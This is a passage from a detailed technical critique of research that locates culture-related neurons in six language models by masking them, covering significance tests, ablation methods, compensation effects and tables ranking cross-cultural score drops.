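| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 58.0 / 35.5* / 57.6 | 71.7 / 56.8* / 71.1 | 55.3 / 48.8* / 54.1 | 58.0 / 59.2 / 57.4 | 79.7 / 71.9* / 78.9 | 74.6 / 70.3 / 74.2 | 78.6 / 78.4 / 78.6 |

### Which losses are significant

Yamamoto and colleagues used 2,000 bootstrap samples to estimate how often random masking would lower a score at least as much as masking the culture-general neurons does. They made this estimate using both the average of the ten random sets and a single set picked from the ten, and counted a loss as significant only if both probabilities were below 5 percent. The second comparison is strict because if even one of the ten sets does as much damage as the culture-general neurons, it comes up in about a tenth of the samples and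 the loss fails the test.

Of the 24 results on cultural tests, 19 pass. Two of the five exceptions are on WorldValuesBench, where phi-4's score rose by 1.5 points and Falcon3's by 1.2. The other three are phi-4 on NormAd and gemma-3-27b-it on CulturalBench and WorldValuesBench.

Masking the culture-general neurons of gemma-3-27b-it lowered its CulturalBench score by 11.6 points, but this drop can't be clearly distinguished from the effect of masking random sets of neurons. Scores with random sets masked varied widely in this model, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points against 0.3 in the smaller Gemma. The published figures would fit nine of the ten random sets having almost no effect and one severely damaging the model's performance. On QNLI, for example, nine scores of about 91 and one of about 58 would give the published average and standard deviation. If so, gemma-3-27b-it probably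 has a few neurons that it can hardly work without, and one random set happened to include some of them.

### Losses beyond the questions that picked the neurons

The BLEnD scores in the table come from questions on education, family and holidays, which CULNIG did not use to find the neurons, so the loss extends to new topics. It also extends to CulturalBench, whose questions come from other people and cover more countries. Llama's score there dropped to 36.9 percent, below the 40 percent that Chiu and colleagues reached by matching the options to the country's name without reading the question.

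Yamamoto and colleagues also tried BLEnD's short-answer questions on the same three topics. They asked about each place in its own language, using 13 languages, and let the model write freely. An answer counted as correct if it contained any of the answers local people had given. Masking the culture-general neurons lowered all six models' scores by 5 to 23 points, while random masking lowered them by 0.2 to 4.5 points. The losses were not confined to a few cultures.

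Guessing scores differ across these tests, so the losses are easier to compare as percentages of each model's margin over guessing before masking. The next table gives these percentages, with the guessing score for short answers taken as zero.

| Model | BLEnD, multiple choice | CulturalBench | NormAd | BLEnD, short answers | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 67 | 30 | 26 | 16 | 8 |
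| gemma-3-27b-it | 59 | 21 | 25 | 19 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 | 38 | 33 | 25 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80 | 74 | 70 | 53 | 44 |
| phi-4 | 74 | 39 | 30 | 25 | 16 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 68 | 32 | 30 | 17 | 13 |

The models other than Llama lost 59 to 74 percent of their margin on BLEnD's multiple-choice questions but only 16 to 25 percent of their correct short answers. Such a large gap is surprising because both tests draw on the same knowledge.

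The question format may explain part of the difference. The multiple-choice version largely tests whether a model can tell countries apart, whereas a model giving a free answer can name several snacks and be right if one of them matches. Language could matter too, because CULNIG selected the neurons using English questions, and a model may answer Korean questions with partly different neurons. Short-answer questions in English would separate the two explanations, but Yamamoto and colleagues asked short-answer questions only in the local languages. Either way, the drop of 21 to 30 points on BLEnD probably overstates how much cultural knowledge the models could no longer use.

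### Where the neurons are

In all six models, most culture-general neurons are in the shallow to middle MLP layers. In gemma-3-12b-it, which has 48 layers numbered from 0, MLP layers 7 and 9 to 14 contain 3,880 of the 8,087 culture-general neurons, or 48 percent. Layer 13 has the most, 785, or about 5 percent of its gate neurons. Some late MLP layers, such as 41 and 43, have none.

Yamamoto and colleagues also masked the top MLP neurons and the top attention neurons separately in this model. Masking the MLP neurons greatly lowered the cultural scores but did not lower the QNLI and MRPC scores. Masking the attention neurons lowered the cultural scores less, and also lowered the QNLI score somewhat. This fits the common view that MLP layers recall stored knowledge while attention modules gather information from the text.

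The location depends on the scoring rule, though. The neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues found by averaging scores over the tokens, which mattered little when masked, are mainly in the very shallow and very deep MLP layers. (CAPE's developers reported culture neurons mainly in the upper layers.)

In gemma-3-12b-it, the BLEnD score continues to level off as masking extends from 1 to 3 percent of MLP neurons. Masking 3 percent, or 22,770 neurons, lowers the score by only 2.6 points more than masking the published set, while CommonsenseQA falls another 5.9 points and QNLI another 7.5. The model still scores 10 points above guessing on BLEnD, and this remaining performance must come from elsewhere in the network.

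### Is the loss cultural?

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude from the comparison tasks that the neurons do not contribute to "universal knowledge" or to general language abilities. On their ICLR 2026 poster, which gives scores for gemma-3-12b-it, they call the effects on non-cultural tests negligible.

That model is one of the milder cases. Llama lost 24.8 points on CommonsenseQA, and its QNLI score fell to 48.6, slightly below chance. The QNLI loss isn't statistically significant, but only because random masking also hurt Llama badly. Because Llama's losses are so broad, they are weak evidence for neurons that serve culture in particular. The other five models lost between 1.6 and 9.8 points on CommonsenseQA, and the loss was significant in all of them except gemma-3-27b-it.

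Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that CommonsenseQA lost points because some of its questions are cultural, like the one about ferrets in Great Britain. A rough calculation gives the number of such questions this would take. Suppose that the cultural questions in CommonsenseQA suffer exactly as much as those in BLEnD and that the rest don't suffer at all. In Llama, masking removed 80 percent of the margin on BLEnD and 44 percent on CommonsenseQA, so the cultural share would have to be

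$$\frac{0.44}{0.80} \approx 0.55$$

or more than half of CommonsenseQA. The same calculation gives about 22 percent for phi-4, 19 percent for Falcon3, 14 percent for Qwen3, 12 percent for the smaller Gemma and 4 percent for the larger one. All six models answered the same questions, so these numbers should be about equal if the explanation were complete. It may be enough for the Gemma models. Llama, and probably phi-4 and Falcon3, must have lost something else too. Sorting the CommonsenseQA questions into cultural and other ones and scoring them separately would settle this cheaply, but the published results don't include it.

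QNLI and MRPC are of limited use here because their inputs contain everything the model needs. Judging whether two sentences mean the same thing requires good reading but almost no knowledge of the world. The same is true of CountryRC, on which masking also did little harm. Scores fell instead on BLEnD, CulturalBench and CommonsenseQA, which require stored knowledge, and on NormAd, which requires it to some extent.

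One would expect this pattern if the neurons helped with cultural knowledge, but also if they helped the model recall facts of any kind. In the second case, performance on CommonsenseQA would fall less because it asks for looser associations. CULNIG's two controls don't distinguish between these explanations because neither involves recall. A neuron that helps retrieve any fact about any named thing would score high on BLEnD and low on both controls, so CULNIG would classify it as culture-general.

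### The missing test on other facts

To test whether these neurons are specific to culture, researchers could mask them and ask the model about facts unrelated to culture, such as the chemical symbol for tungsten or the number of moons of Mars. The questions should have four options, like those in BLEnD, and the unmasked model should get about as many right as it does on BLEnD, so that both scores have the same room to fall. If masking sharply lowered the BLEnD score but barely changed the other, the neurons would be cultural in a meaningful sense. If both scores fell by similar amounts, "culture-general" would be the wrong name for neurons that serve factual recall. A result in between would give an idea of how many of the neurons serve each function.

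Running the test in reverse would also help, by applying CULNIG to the science questions and masking the neurons it finds. If the model still did about as well on BLEnD, the case for separate neurons would be much stronger.

No study of culture neurons seems to have run this control. Zou and colleagues worked with learned directions in a layer's output instead of single neurons. When they removed ten culture-related directions at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on cultural questions fell from 57 to 31 percent. Removing ten random directions did little, but they did not compare the drop with the effect on other kinds of fact.

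Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on other abilities in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They took 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) and found the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task in six large models. They then disabled each task's neurons and tested the model on every other task, for 2,070 combinations. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks from the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks from other domains. The separation was sharpest for language (20.4 points against less than 0.5) and much weaker for social reasoning (7.9 against 2.0).

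So sets of neurons can be fairly specific to one kind of task, which makes a specifically cultural set plausible. But these four domains differ from one another far more than a question about Mexican snacks differs from one about chemical symbols. Cultural and scientific questions both require recalling a stored fact, so the closest comparison in this experiment would be two tasks from a single domain, where the overlap was large.

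### How hard is the random control to beat?

Another advantage of Han and colleagues' design is that it compares neurons that matter for one task with neurons that matter equally for another. Yamamoto and colleagues compare important neurons with random ones, most of which probably don't matter for any particular task.

The random sets have the same number of neurons as the culture-general set, but the paper does not mention matching them in any other way. A plain random draw from gemma-3-12b-it would take about 35 percent of its neurons from the attention modules and spread the rest evenly over 48 layers. The culture-general set is mostly MLP neurons, and almost half of it is in seven layers. It also probably contains neurons with unusually large values, because a neuron's value is a factor in its attribution score. Zeroing thousands of strongly active neurons in a narrow band of layers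 might do a lot of damage regardless of what those neurons do.

The comparison tasks answer this worry in part. General damage to layers 7 to 14 should have hurt QNLI and CommonsenseQA as well, and in the Gemma models it barely did. A better control would still be easy to build. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, drew random sets with the same number of units of each type as the set under test. They measure how necessary a set is for a task by

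$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{random}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{masked}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}}$$

Using the published scores and Yamamoto and colleagues' simpler random sets, the culture-general neurons of gemma-3-12b-it have a necessity of 0.40 for BLEnD and 0.05 for CommonsenseQA. Llama's have a necessity of 0.42 and 0.27, respectively. The neurons matter about equally for BLEnD in both models, but they matter mainly for BLEnD only in Gemma.

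Li and Subramani also masked the neurons of one task and tested the model on others, using five smaller models and six tasks, two of which require stored knowledge. Performance on each task fell far more when its own neurons were masked than when another task's were. This agrees with Han and colleagues. However, the neurons varied a lot from one question to the next. Li and Subramani selected the 10 percent of neurons with the highest scores for each question. Neurons selected on at least half of a task's questions made up only about 4 percent of a typical question's set. Two ways of scoring neurons for the same task also produced very different sets, with only 16 percent of the neurons in at least one set appearing in both.

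If cultural questions behave in the same way, gemma-3-12b-it needs only a small part of its 8,087 neurons for each question, and a different part for different questions, rather than using them all as a single module. Another scoring method might select a rather different set of neurons whose masking has a similar effect.

### What zeroing does to a neuron

Masking sets a neuron's activation to zero, which is an arbitrary value. A neuron whose activation is normally far from zero may never reach it on real text, and setting thousands of neurons to zero at once could put the model in a state that never occurred in training. The model might then fail because the state is unusual rather than because it lacks some piece of information.

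One can write a neuron's value on a question $x$ as a constant average plus a variation:

$$n(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zeroing a neuron removes both its average value $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$, the part that differs between questions and can therefore carry information about them. Replacing the value with its average (mean ablation) removes only $\delta(x)$. A neuron might have a value near 5 on every question, and later layers might depend on that constant. Zeroing this neuron would do harm even though its value carries no information about Mexico or snacks. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) draws this distinction for attention heads, so it treats a large effect of zeroing only as evidence that the model does worse when the component is removed completely. CULNIG's attribution score has the same weakness as zeroing, since it multiplies the gradient by the whole value, including $\mu$.

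Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and treat any change to a neuron as a dose on a scale. They worked with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that are otherwise alike. If $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the present one, then setting the neuron to $v$ is a dose of

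$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that $m = 2$. On the true statement, $\Delta = 1 - 3 = -2$, and zeroing is a dose of $2 \times 2/(-2) = -2$, which goes well past the value for the false statement. On the false statement, $\Delta = 2$ and the dose is $+2$, so zeroing makes the neuron's signal twice as strong as normal. In both cases, zeroing makes the neuron push toward "false". Zeroing would erase the signal only if the two values were the same distance from zero on opposite sides. When Yamamoto and colleagues mask 8,087 neurons, each neuron gets its own dose on each question, and nobody knows what those doses are.

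In practice, the choice of replacement value seems to matter little. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. Han and colleagues mainly replaced each neuron's value with its value on an altered version of the problem, but got similar results when they used averages or zeros instead.

A third comparison, in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), covers several of the model families used here. It reports that the losses from zeroing and from mean ablation correlate at 0.988 or higher for Llama, Falcon and Phi, and at 0.766 for Gemma. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the replacement value was a single average over all units in all layers. In those models it was within about a thousandth of zero, so the two procedures were almost the same. The lower figure for Gemma is more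 interesting, because Yamamoto and colleagues did most of their detailed work on a Gemma model and report results only for zeroing. Repeating the BLEnD test with each neuron's own average as the replacement would take little work.

### Thousands of neurons at once

CULNIG scores each neuron on the assumption that all the others stay active, but Yamamoto and colleagues then mask thousands together, and the individual effects may not add up. If two neurons have the same function, each may get a low score because the other compensates for its loss, but masking both would reduce performance. If one neuron depends on another, both may get high scores even though masking both reduces performance no more than masking one.

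Yamamoto and colleagues split the culture-general neurons of gemma-3-12b-it by whether their search with NormAd also found them, then masked each part separately. Masking the 1,347 neurons that it also found lowered the BLEnD score by 9.0 points, and masking the other 6,740 lowered it by 12.8. These drops sum to 21.9 points before rounding, while masking all 8,087 neurons together lowered the score by 26.3. So each part compensates to some degree for the loss of the other, but most of the effect is additive. Masking the smaller part also lowers the score far more per neuron, which suggests that many of the 8,087 neurons contribute little.

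Researchers can hardly avoid working with large sets of neurons if knowledge is spread out. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that a fact can be scattered over many neurons, some of which contribute only a little, so the neurons researchers identify have limited influence on the model's output. *The Culture Within* (2026) gives an example from cultural reasoning, testing whether a model resists a stated norm that contradicts the norms of the country in question. In a Qwen model, one learned feature predicted this resistance with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but intervening on that feature changed only about 3% of answers.

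### When other parts compensate

A model can also lose a component with little visible effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for single attention heads and on all kinds of ordinary text, although the amount of repair varies from head to head.

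Ahmad and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the apparent repair, which is that disabling neurons weakens opposition that was already present, rather than triggering a response to the damage. In four models, they found one or two MLP neurons that carried more than half of the model's judgment on whether a statement was true. Of 81 units they examined further along in the network, 52 worked against these main neurons even when nothing was disabled. Weakening the main neurons' signal also weakened this opposition, in a nearly straight line, so the final answer changed less than it otherwise would have.

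Compensation of this kind makes masking underestimate what a component does. This does not weaken the main finding, because the true contribution of the culture-general neurons to BLEnD could only be larger than measured. But it makes small effects hard to interpret. If masking hardly changes QNLI performance, the neurons may not contribute to QNLI, or they may contribute while other parts of the model compensate for their loss. The claim that culture-general neurons do not support general abilities rests entirely on small effects, so it needs more evidence than the claim that they help the model answer cultural questions.

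### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Researchers have raised similar doubts about the search for neurons behind single facts since Dai and colleagues began it. Geva and colleagues had shown that MLP neurons respond to fairly shallow patterns in text, and Dai and colleagues then claimed that the same layers store facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls that claim ambitious and objects to the step from patterns to knowledge.

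*Darkness Visible* (2026) repeats Dai and colleagues' method on 20 prompts in one layer of a small model. Many of the same neurons ranked at the top for nearly every prompt, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter", which is odd if they store separate facts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 points instead of lowering it. The paper suggests that these neurons may steer the model toward words like "the", and that attribution scores don't distinguish neurons that influence an answer from neurons that store it.

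Twenty prompts and one layer are limited evidence, and the main result doesn't apply to culture-general neurons, since masking those clearly lowers the scores. The idea that these neurons help the model find cultural facts stored elsewhere is harder to dismiss. Such neurons would get high attribution scores, and masking them would lower BLEnD scores, just as if they stored the facts themselves.

There is also evidence that models store facts, or at least access them, very locally. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identifies single MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to one person or place. Suppressing such a neuron made the model unable to recall facts about that entity, and activating it was often enough to bring them back. For comparison, the experiments also activated the wrong entity's neuron. This is a much harder test than activating random neurons, because the wrong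 neuron is just as important to the model, but for a different entity.

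## What does masking one culture's neurons do to that culture and to related ones?

The neurons CULNIG finds for a country matter most for that country. In all six models, masking the China-specific neurons lowered the score on China more than the score on any of the other fifteen places in BLEnD, and masking South Korea's neurons likewise lowered the score on South Korea most. The effects on other cultures are harder to interpret. Masking Mexico's neurons affected the score on Spain more than the scores on most other places, as one would expect if related cultures share neurons. But masking China's neurons also affected the score on Spain, and more than it affected the score on North or South Korea.

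### Forty-eight masks and sixteen cultures

Yamamoto and colleagues masked the neurons of eight countries, one country at a time, in each of the six models. The countries are far apart on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries by how their residents answered the World Values Survey. The 48 sets of masked neurons range from 345 to 5,061 neurons, or 0.05 to 0.27 percent of a model's neurons. Like the culture-general neurons, they are mostly in the shallow to middle MLP layers.

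After each masking, the model answered the BLEnD test questions about all sixteen places. If $A_e$ is the accuracy on the questions about place $e$, the drop caused by masking the neurons of country $c$ is

$$\Delta_{c,e} = A_e(\text{nothing masked}) - A_e(\text{neurons of } c \text{ masked})$$

Yamamoto and colleagues ranked the sixteen drops within each model, giving rank 1 to the largest, and averaged the ranks over the six models.

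Ranking the drops gives every model equal weight. Llama loses several points even from random masking, so it could dominate an average of the drops themselves. But ranks don't show how large the drops are. For example, Mexico and Spain could rank first and second whether they lost 10 and 9 points or 10 and 1, and a country near the bottom of the ranking may not have lost any.

The next two tables show the average ranks. Each row corresponds to one country's neurons, and each column to the place the questions were about. The first table covers the eight target countries, with each country's rank for its own neurons in bold.

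| Neurons masked | China | Indonesia | Iran | Mexico | South Korea | Spain | UK | USA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | **1.00** | 8.83 | 6.33 | 10.50 | 10.83 | 3.67 | 7.83 | 8.17 |
| Indonesia | 9.83 | **1.17** | 11.50 | 9.00 | 8.33 | 7.17 | 8.17 | 7.83 |
| Iran | 8.33 | 4.00 | **3.50** | 9.17 | 11.33 | 9.33 | 10.83 | 11.17 |
| Mexico | 10.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 | **1.17** | 9.50 | 3.83 | 8.67 | 7.00 |
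| South Korea | 4.33 | 5.33 | 9.50 | 6.17 | **1.00** | 5.50 | 9.67 | 11.67 |
| Spain | 7.00 | 4.67 | 8.50 | 4.33 | 10.33 | **2.00** | 3.17 | 7.33 |
| UK | 9.83 | 8.00 | 11.67 | 10.17 | 10.33 | 3.17 | **1.17** | 5.17 |
| USA | 7.33 | 6.33 | 8.83 | 6.33 | 9.67 | 7.83 | 5.67 | **1.67** |

The second table covers the other eight places.

| Neurons masked | Algeria | Assam | Azerbaijan | Ethiopia | Greece | North Korea | Northern Nigeria | West Java |
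|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 14.17 | 12.17 | 5.67 | 13.50 | 8.33 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 10.00 |
| Indonesia | 9.67 | 8.50 | 11.33 | 12.50 | 10.67 | 11.33 | 7.00 | 2.00 |
| Iran | 8.00 | 9.83 | 4.83 | 12.83 | 8.50 | 13.00 | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Mexico | 10.33 | 10.83 | 8.17 | 11.50 | 12.50 | 11.67 | 9.00 | 7.83 |
| South Korea | 12.33 | 11.00 | 9.67 | 12.33 | 8.33 | 6.50 | 11.67 | 11.00 |
| Spain | 13.17 | 11.17 | 8.33 | 14.00 | 8.17 | 12.83 | 12.83 | 8.17 |
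| UK | 7.33 | 9.83 | 7.67 | 14.33 | 7.67 | 13.00 | 9.67 | 7.00 |
| USA | 8.00 | 12.00 | 8.17 | 12.50 | 8.17 | 12.50 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

Some of the differences in these tables are surely noise. Suppose the target always comes first and the other fifteen places follow in random order. Each of them then has an expected rank of 9, and the standard deviation of its average over six models is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\sqrt{\frac{15^2 - 1}{12}} \approx 1.76$$

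So an average of 7.5 or 10.5 means very little. About three of the 120 pairs of a target and another place should average 5.5 or less by chance. Fifteen do, so the order isn't random. However, this calculation treats the six models as independent, although they all answered the same questions and probably learned from much of the same text.

### The target culture

Whichever country's neurons are masked, that country has the lowest average rank across the six models. China and South Korea each came first in all six, which would happen to a given country about once in 17 million tries if the order were random. Mexico, Indonesia and the United Kingdom each came first in five models and second in the sixth, for an average of 1.17. The United States averages 1.67 and Spain 2.00.

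This result partly reflects how CULNIG selects neurons, because its z-score filter keeps only those that contribute more than average to questions about the target culture. But the test questions cover topics that CULNIG did not use to find the neurons, and the largest drops on CulturalBench also tended to be in the target cultures. The neurons therefore seem to help with questions about a country in general rather than with a few topics.

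The number of neurons doesn't explain which targets do best. China came first every time, though its sets are the smallest on average, about 1,930 neurons per model. Iran has by far the weakest result, and its sets average about 2,180 neurons, slightly above the eight-country average.

Iran's average rank for its own neurons is 3.50, barely ahead of Indonesia's 4.00. The ranks across the six models add up to 21 and 24, so a change of three places in a single model would have produced a tie. Calling these neurons "specific" to Iran therefore overstates the result.

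The test questions may be part of the reason. In the multiple-choice set that Myung and colleagues describe, 91 percent of Iran's questions on education, family and holidays are about holidays (2,135 of 2,358), compared with 64 to 72 percent for the other seven targets. These 2,135 questions come from at most 92 templates, so many must repeat the same question with different wrong options. If Yamamoto and colleagues' selection had a similar mix, Iran's score would depend heavily on a few questions about holidays.

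### Neighbors, relatives and others

Indonesia and West Java are the clearest case of related cultures. When Indonesia's neurons are masked, West Java has an average rank of 2.00, and the next place, Northern Nigeria, has 7.00. But West Java is part of Indonesia, so this result is weak evidence on whether two separate cultures share neurons.

In three other pairs, masking either culture's neurons affects the other. Masking Mexico's neurons gives Spain a rank of 3.83, and masking Spain's gives Mexico 4.33. Between the United Kingdom and the United States the ranks are 5.17 and 5.67, and between Spain and the United Kingdom they are 3.17 both ways. On their ICLR poster, Yamamoto and colleagues say that neurons "may be shared" between cultures that have a common language or are geographically close.

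Geography is not a very convincing explanation for Spain and the United Kingdom, though. Algeria is much closer to Spain than the United Kingdom is, but its rank for Spain's neurons is 13.17, and only Ethiopia ranks lower.

The link between Mexico and Spain also looks less special next to the other ranks for Mexico's neurons. Indonesia's average rank over six models is 4.00, almost the same as Spain's 3.83, though Mexico and Indonesia have no common language, are on opposite sides of the Pacific and had different colonial rulers for most of their history.

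This happens repeatedly. Of the fifteen pairs with an average rank of 5.5 or less, eight have a fairly obvious tie of region, language or history:

- Indonesia's neurons and West Java
- Mexico's neurons and Spain
- Spain's neurons and Mexico
- Spain's neurons and the United Kingdom
- the United Kingdom's neurons and Spain
- the United Kingdom's neurons and the United States
- Iran's neurons and Azerbaijan
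- South Korea's neurons and China

In the other seven pairs, the affected place is always Spain, Indonesia or West Java. Spain ranks high when China's or South Korea's neurons are masked, and Indonesia when Iran's, Mexico's, South Korea's or Spain's are. Ethiopia never has an average rank better than 11.50. Some places evidently lose a lot, or very little, almost regardless of whose neurons are masked, which affects what we can infer from a high rank for any particular pair.

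Some effects also go only one way. Masking South Korea's neurons gives China a rank of 4.33, but masking China's gives South Korea 10.83, which is worse than chance. Masking Iran's neurons gives Indonesia 4.00, while masking Indonesia's gives Iran 11.50. If two countries share some neurons, masking either country's set switches those neurons off, so one would expect the effect to be roughly mutual.

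North Korea also ranks surprisingly low for South Korea's neurons, at 6.50, behind Indonesia, Spain and Mexico, although the two Koreas share a language and, until 1945, a history. The low rank might reflect a weakness of accuracy as a measure. When Myung and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the North, for example, it often described life in the South. A model that answers this way uses the same knowledge for both countries, but that knowledge often leads to the wrong option for North Korea. Masking the neurons that hold it could then remove few correct answers about the North, or add some, even if the two countries share those neurons completely.

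### Region, language and religion

Yamamoto and colleagues also averaged the ranks inside and outside the target's region, and did the same for language groups. The captions of the two tables with these averages describe the effects of masking the culture-general neurons in a single model. This must be a mistake, because the figures match the six-model averages for culture-specific neurons.

The published regional figures cover whole continents, so "Asia" includes Iran and Azerbaijan as well as the Koreas. The next table averages the ranks above for each of the eight targets, leaving out the target itself. The language columns compare the one other place that shares the target's language in BLEnD, if there is one, with all the rest.

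| Neurons masked | Same region | Other regions | Same language | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.42 | 9.54 | 5.17 (USA) | 9.26 |
| Spain | 5.67 | 9.44 | 4.33 (Mexico) | 9.26 |
| USA | 6.33 | 9.14 | 5.67 (UK) | 9.19 |
| Mexico | 7.00 | 9.13 | 3.83 (Spain) | 9.36 |
| Iran | 8.09 | 9.48 | none | |
| South Korea | 8.19 | 9.71 | 6.50 (North Korea) | 9.18 |
| China | 8.76 | 9.21 | none | |
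| Indonesia | 8.97 | 9.00 | none | |

Region seems to matter for the two European targets and hardly at all for China and Indonesia. But BLEnD has only three European countries, so the average for each European target covers just the other two. Greece ranks 7.67 for the United Kingdom's neurons and 8.17 for Spain's, and neither rank is distinguishable from noise. The European effect therefore comes almost entirely from the link between Spain and the United Kingdom.

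For the Asian targets, the region is so large that the average hides big differences within it. Masking Indonesia's neurons strongly affects West Java, but the other six Asian places have an average rank of 10.14, worse than the places outside Asia. A narrower region doesn't give a consistent result either. If East Asia includes only China and the two Koreas, masking South Korea's neurons gives China and North Korea an average rank of 5.42, while masking China's neurons gives the two Koreas an average of 9.17.

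A shared language predicts the ranks better. In all five comparisons, the place with the same language has a clearly lower rank than the average of the rest, with a mean of 5.1 compared with about 9.2. These five comparisons come from only three pairs of places, though, and two of those pairs, Spain with Mexico and the United Kingdom with the United States, are also among the three whose human answers overlap most in BLEnD. The questions and answers were in English, so the result can't come from the model getting worse at reading or writing Spanish or Korean.

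The ranks for Iran's neurons suggest a different grouping. The six places with the lowest ranks are Iran, Indonesia, Azerbaijan, West Java, Northern Nigeria and Algeria, which are the six places in BLEnD where most people are Muslims. Excluding Iran, their average rank is 5.63, compared with 10.43 for the remaining ten places. If the fifteen places other than Iran were ordered at random, these five would have the five lowest ranks about once in 3,000 tries.

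That figure overstates the evidence, since one can find some pattern in most tables of this size by looking for it afterwards. The pattern mostly disappears for Indonesia, which has more Muslims than Iran. Apart from West Java, the Muslim-majority places have an average rank of 9.88 for Indonesia's neurons. Religion might still explain what Iran's neurons respond to, for example if many of them help with questions about fasting or food rules. Checking which Iranian questions masking hurts most would test this.

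### Masks that lower every score

In several cases, masking a country's neurons lowered the scores for every culture. One example is Llama's Indonesian set, which contains only 0.12 percent of the model's neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the neurons in such sets may be important for understanding the test itself.

The average ranks don't show this. A mask that lowers accuracy by 20 points for Indonesia, 19 for West Java and between 10 and 18 for every other culture would produce the same ranks as one that lowers it by 20 points for Indonesia, 5 for West Java and almost nothing for the rest. The first mask would mainly have damaged the model, while the second would have removed something specifically Indonesian.

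Scores on CommonsenseQA and QNLI would help tell the two apart, but Yamamoto and colleagues report only cultural tests for the culture-specific sets. A simple alternative would be to subtract the average drop across all sixteen places from each place's own drop. For the first mask, this would remove most of Indonesia's 20-point drop.

### No clear pattern on etiquette

Unlike on BLEnD and CulturalBench, the target countries did not stand out on NormAd, which tests etiquette. Masking Mexico's neurons, for instance, did not reliably hurt judgments about manners in Mexico more than judgments about manners elsewhere. Yamamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that models may represent cultural knowledge in different neurons from etiquette and values.

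The test may be too small to show an effect. NormAd has about 35 stories per country, so each story accounts for almost 3 percentage points of a country's score. In gemma-3-12b-it, masking all 8,087 culture-general neurons lowered the NormAd score by 6.5 points, or between two and three stories per country. A single country's set has about a third as many neurons, so its effect could easily be too small to detect. CulturalBench has even fewer questions per country, about 27, but masking the culture-general neurons lowered the same model's score there by 16 points, which makes differences between countries easier to detect.

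Using NormAd instead of BLEnD to find culture-general neurons also produced evidence against separate neurons for etiquette. Yamamoto and colleagues tested both sets of neurons on the held-out half of the NormAd stories. Masking the neurons found with NormAd lowered the score by 5.7 points, and masking those found with BLEnD lowered it by 4.7, even though the BLEnD questions are about things like snacks and sports. Masking only the 6,740 BLEnD neurons that the NormAd search had not found still lowered it by 4.3 points. They conclude that the same neurons can encode both knowledge and values, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the missing pattern for single countries.

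## Do the effects on related cultures mean that those cultures share neurons?

Yamamoto and colleagues infer from the ranks that related cultures share neurons. Masking Mexico's neurons lowers the score on Spain, so some of those neurons must have been helping with Spanish questions. If the contributions of single neurons simply added up, the drop for culture $B$ after masking the neurons of culture $A$ would be

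$$\Delta_{A,B} \approx \sum_{n \in N_A} s_B(n)$$

where $N_A$ is the set of neurons specific to $A$, and $s_B(n)$ is what neuron $n$ contributes to correct answers about $B$. For $B$ to lose points, at least some neurons in $N_A$ have to help with $B$.

The inference is hard to fault in this minimal sense, but it would also hold for two unrelated cultures. The more interesting claim is that Mexico and Spain share neurons because they are related. For that to be true, masking Mexico's neurons must reduce performance on Spain more than masking an unrelated country's neurons does.

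Neither claim implies that the two countries' sets, $N_A$ and $N_B$, overlap, because a neuron can help a model answer questions about Spain without ranking in the top 0.3 percent for Spain.

### Cultures that lose points under any mask

Spain has an average rank of 5.79 across the seven masks of other countries' neurons, and Indonesia has 5.88. Ethiopia averages 12.94 across all eight masks. If the order were random, each place would average about 9, give or take 0.7. So a rank of about 4 is less notable for Spain than it would be for Ethiopia.

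Part of the reason may be that scores can fall further for countries the model knows well. If a mask removed a tenth of each country's margin over the 25 percent expected from guessing, a country with a score of 75 percent would lose 5 points and one with 45 percent would lose 2. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the United States and the United Kingdom average only 8.33 and 7.72, and models usually know a lot about both.

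Whatever the cause, one can correct for it by comparing each rank with the same culture's average rank when other countries' neurons are masked, leaving out the mask of its own neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their published ranks are enough to calculate it. For Mexico's neurons and Spain, for example, the comparison is between 3.83 and the average of Spain's ranks for the other six countries' neurons:

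$$\frac{3.67 + 7.17 + 9.33 + 5.50 + 3.17 + 7.83}{6} \approx 6.11$$

| Neurons masked | Culture tested | Rank | Its average rank under the other masks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | West Java | 2.00 | 8.48 | 6.5 |
| Spain | UK | 3.17 | 8.47 | 5.3 |
| South Korea | North Korea | 6.50 | 11.69 | 5.2 |
| South Korea | China | 4.33 | 8.72 | 4.4 |
| Spain | Mexico | 4.33 | 8.56 | 4.2 |
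| UK | USA | 5.17 | 8.86 | 3.7 |
| Iran | Azerbaijan | 4.83 | 8.43 | 3.6 |
| UK | Spain | 3.17 | 6.22 | 3.1 |
| China | Spain | 3.67 | 6.14 | 2.5 |
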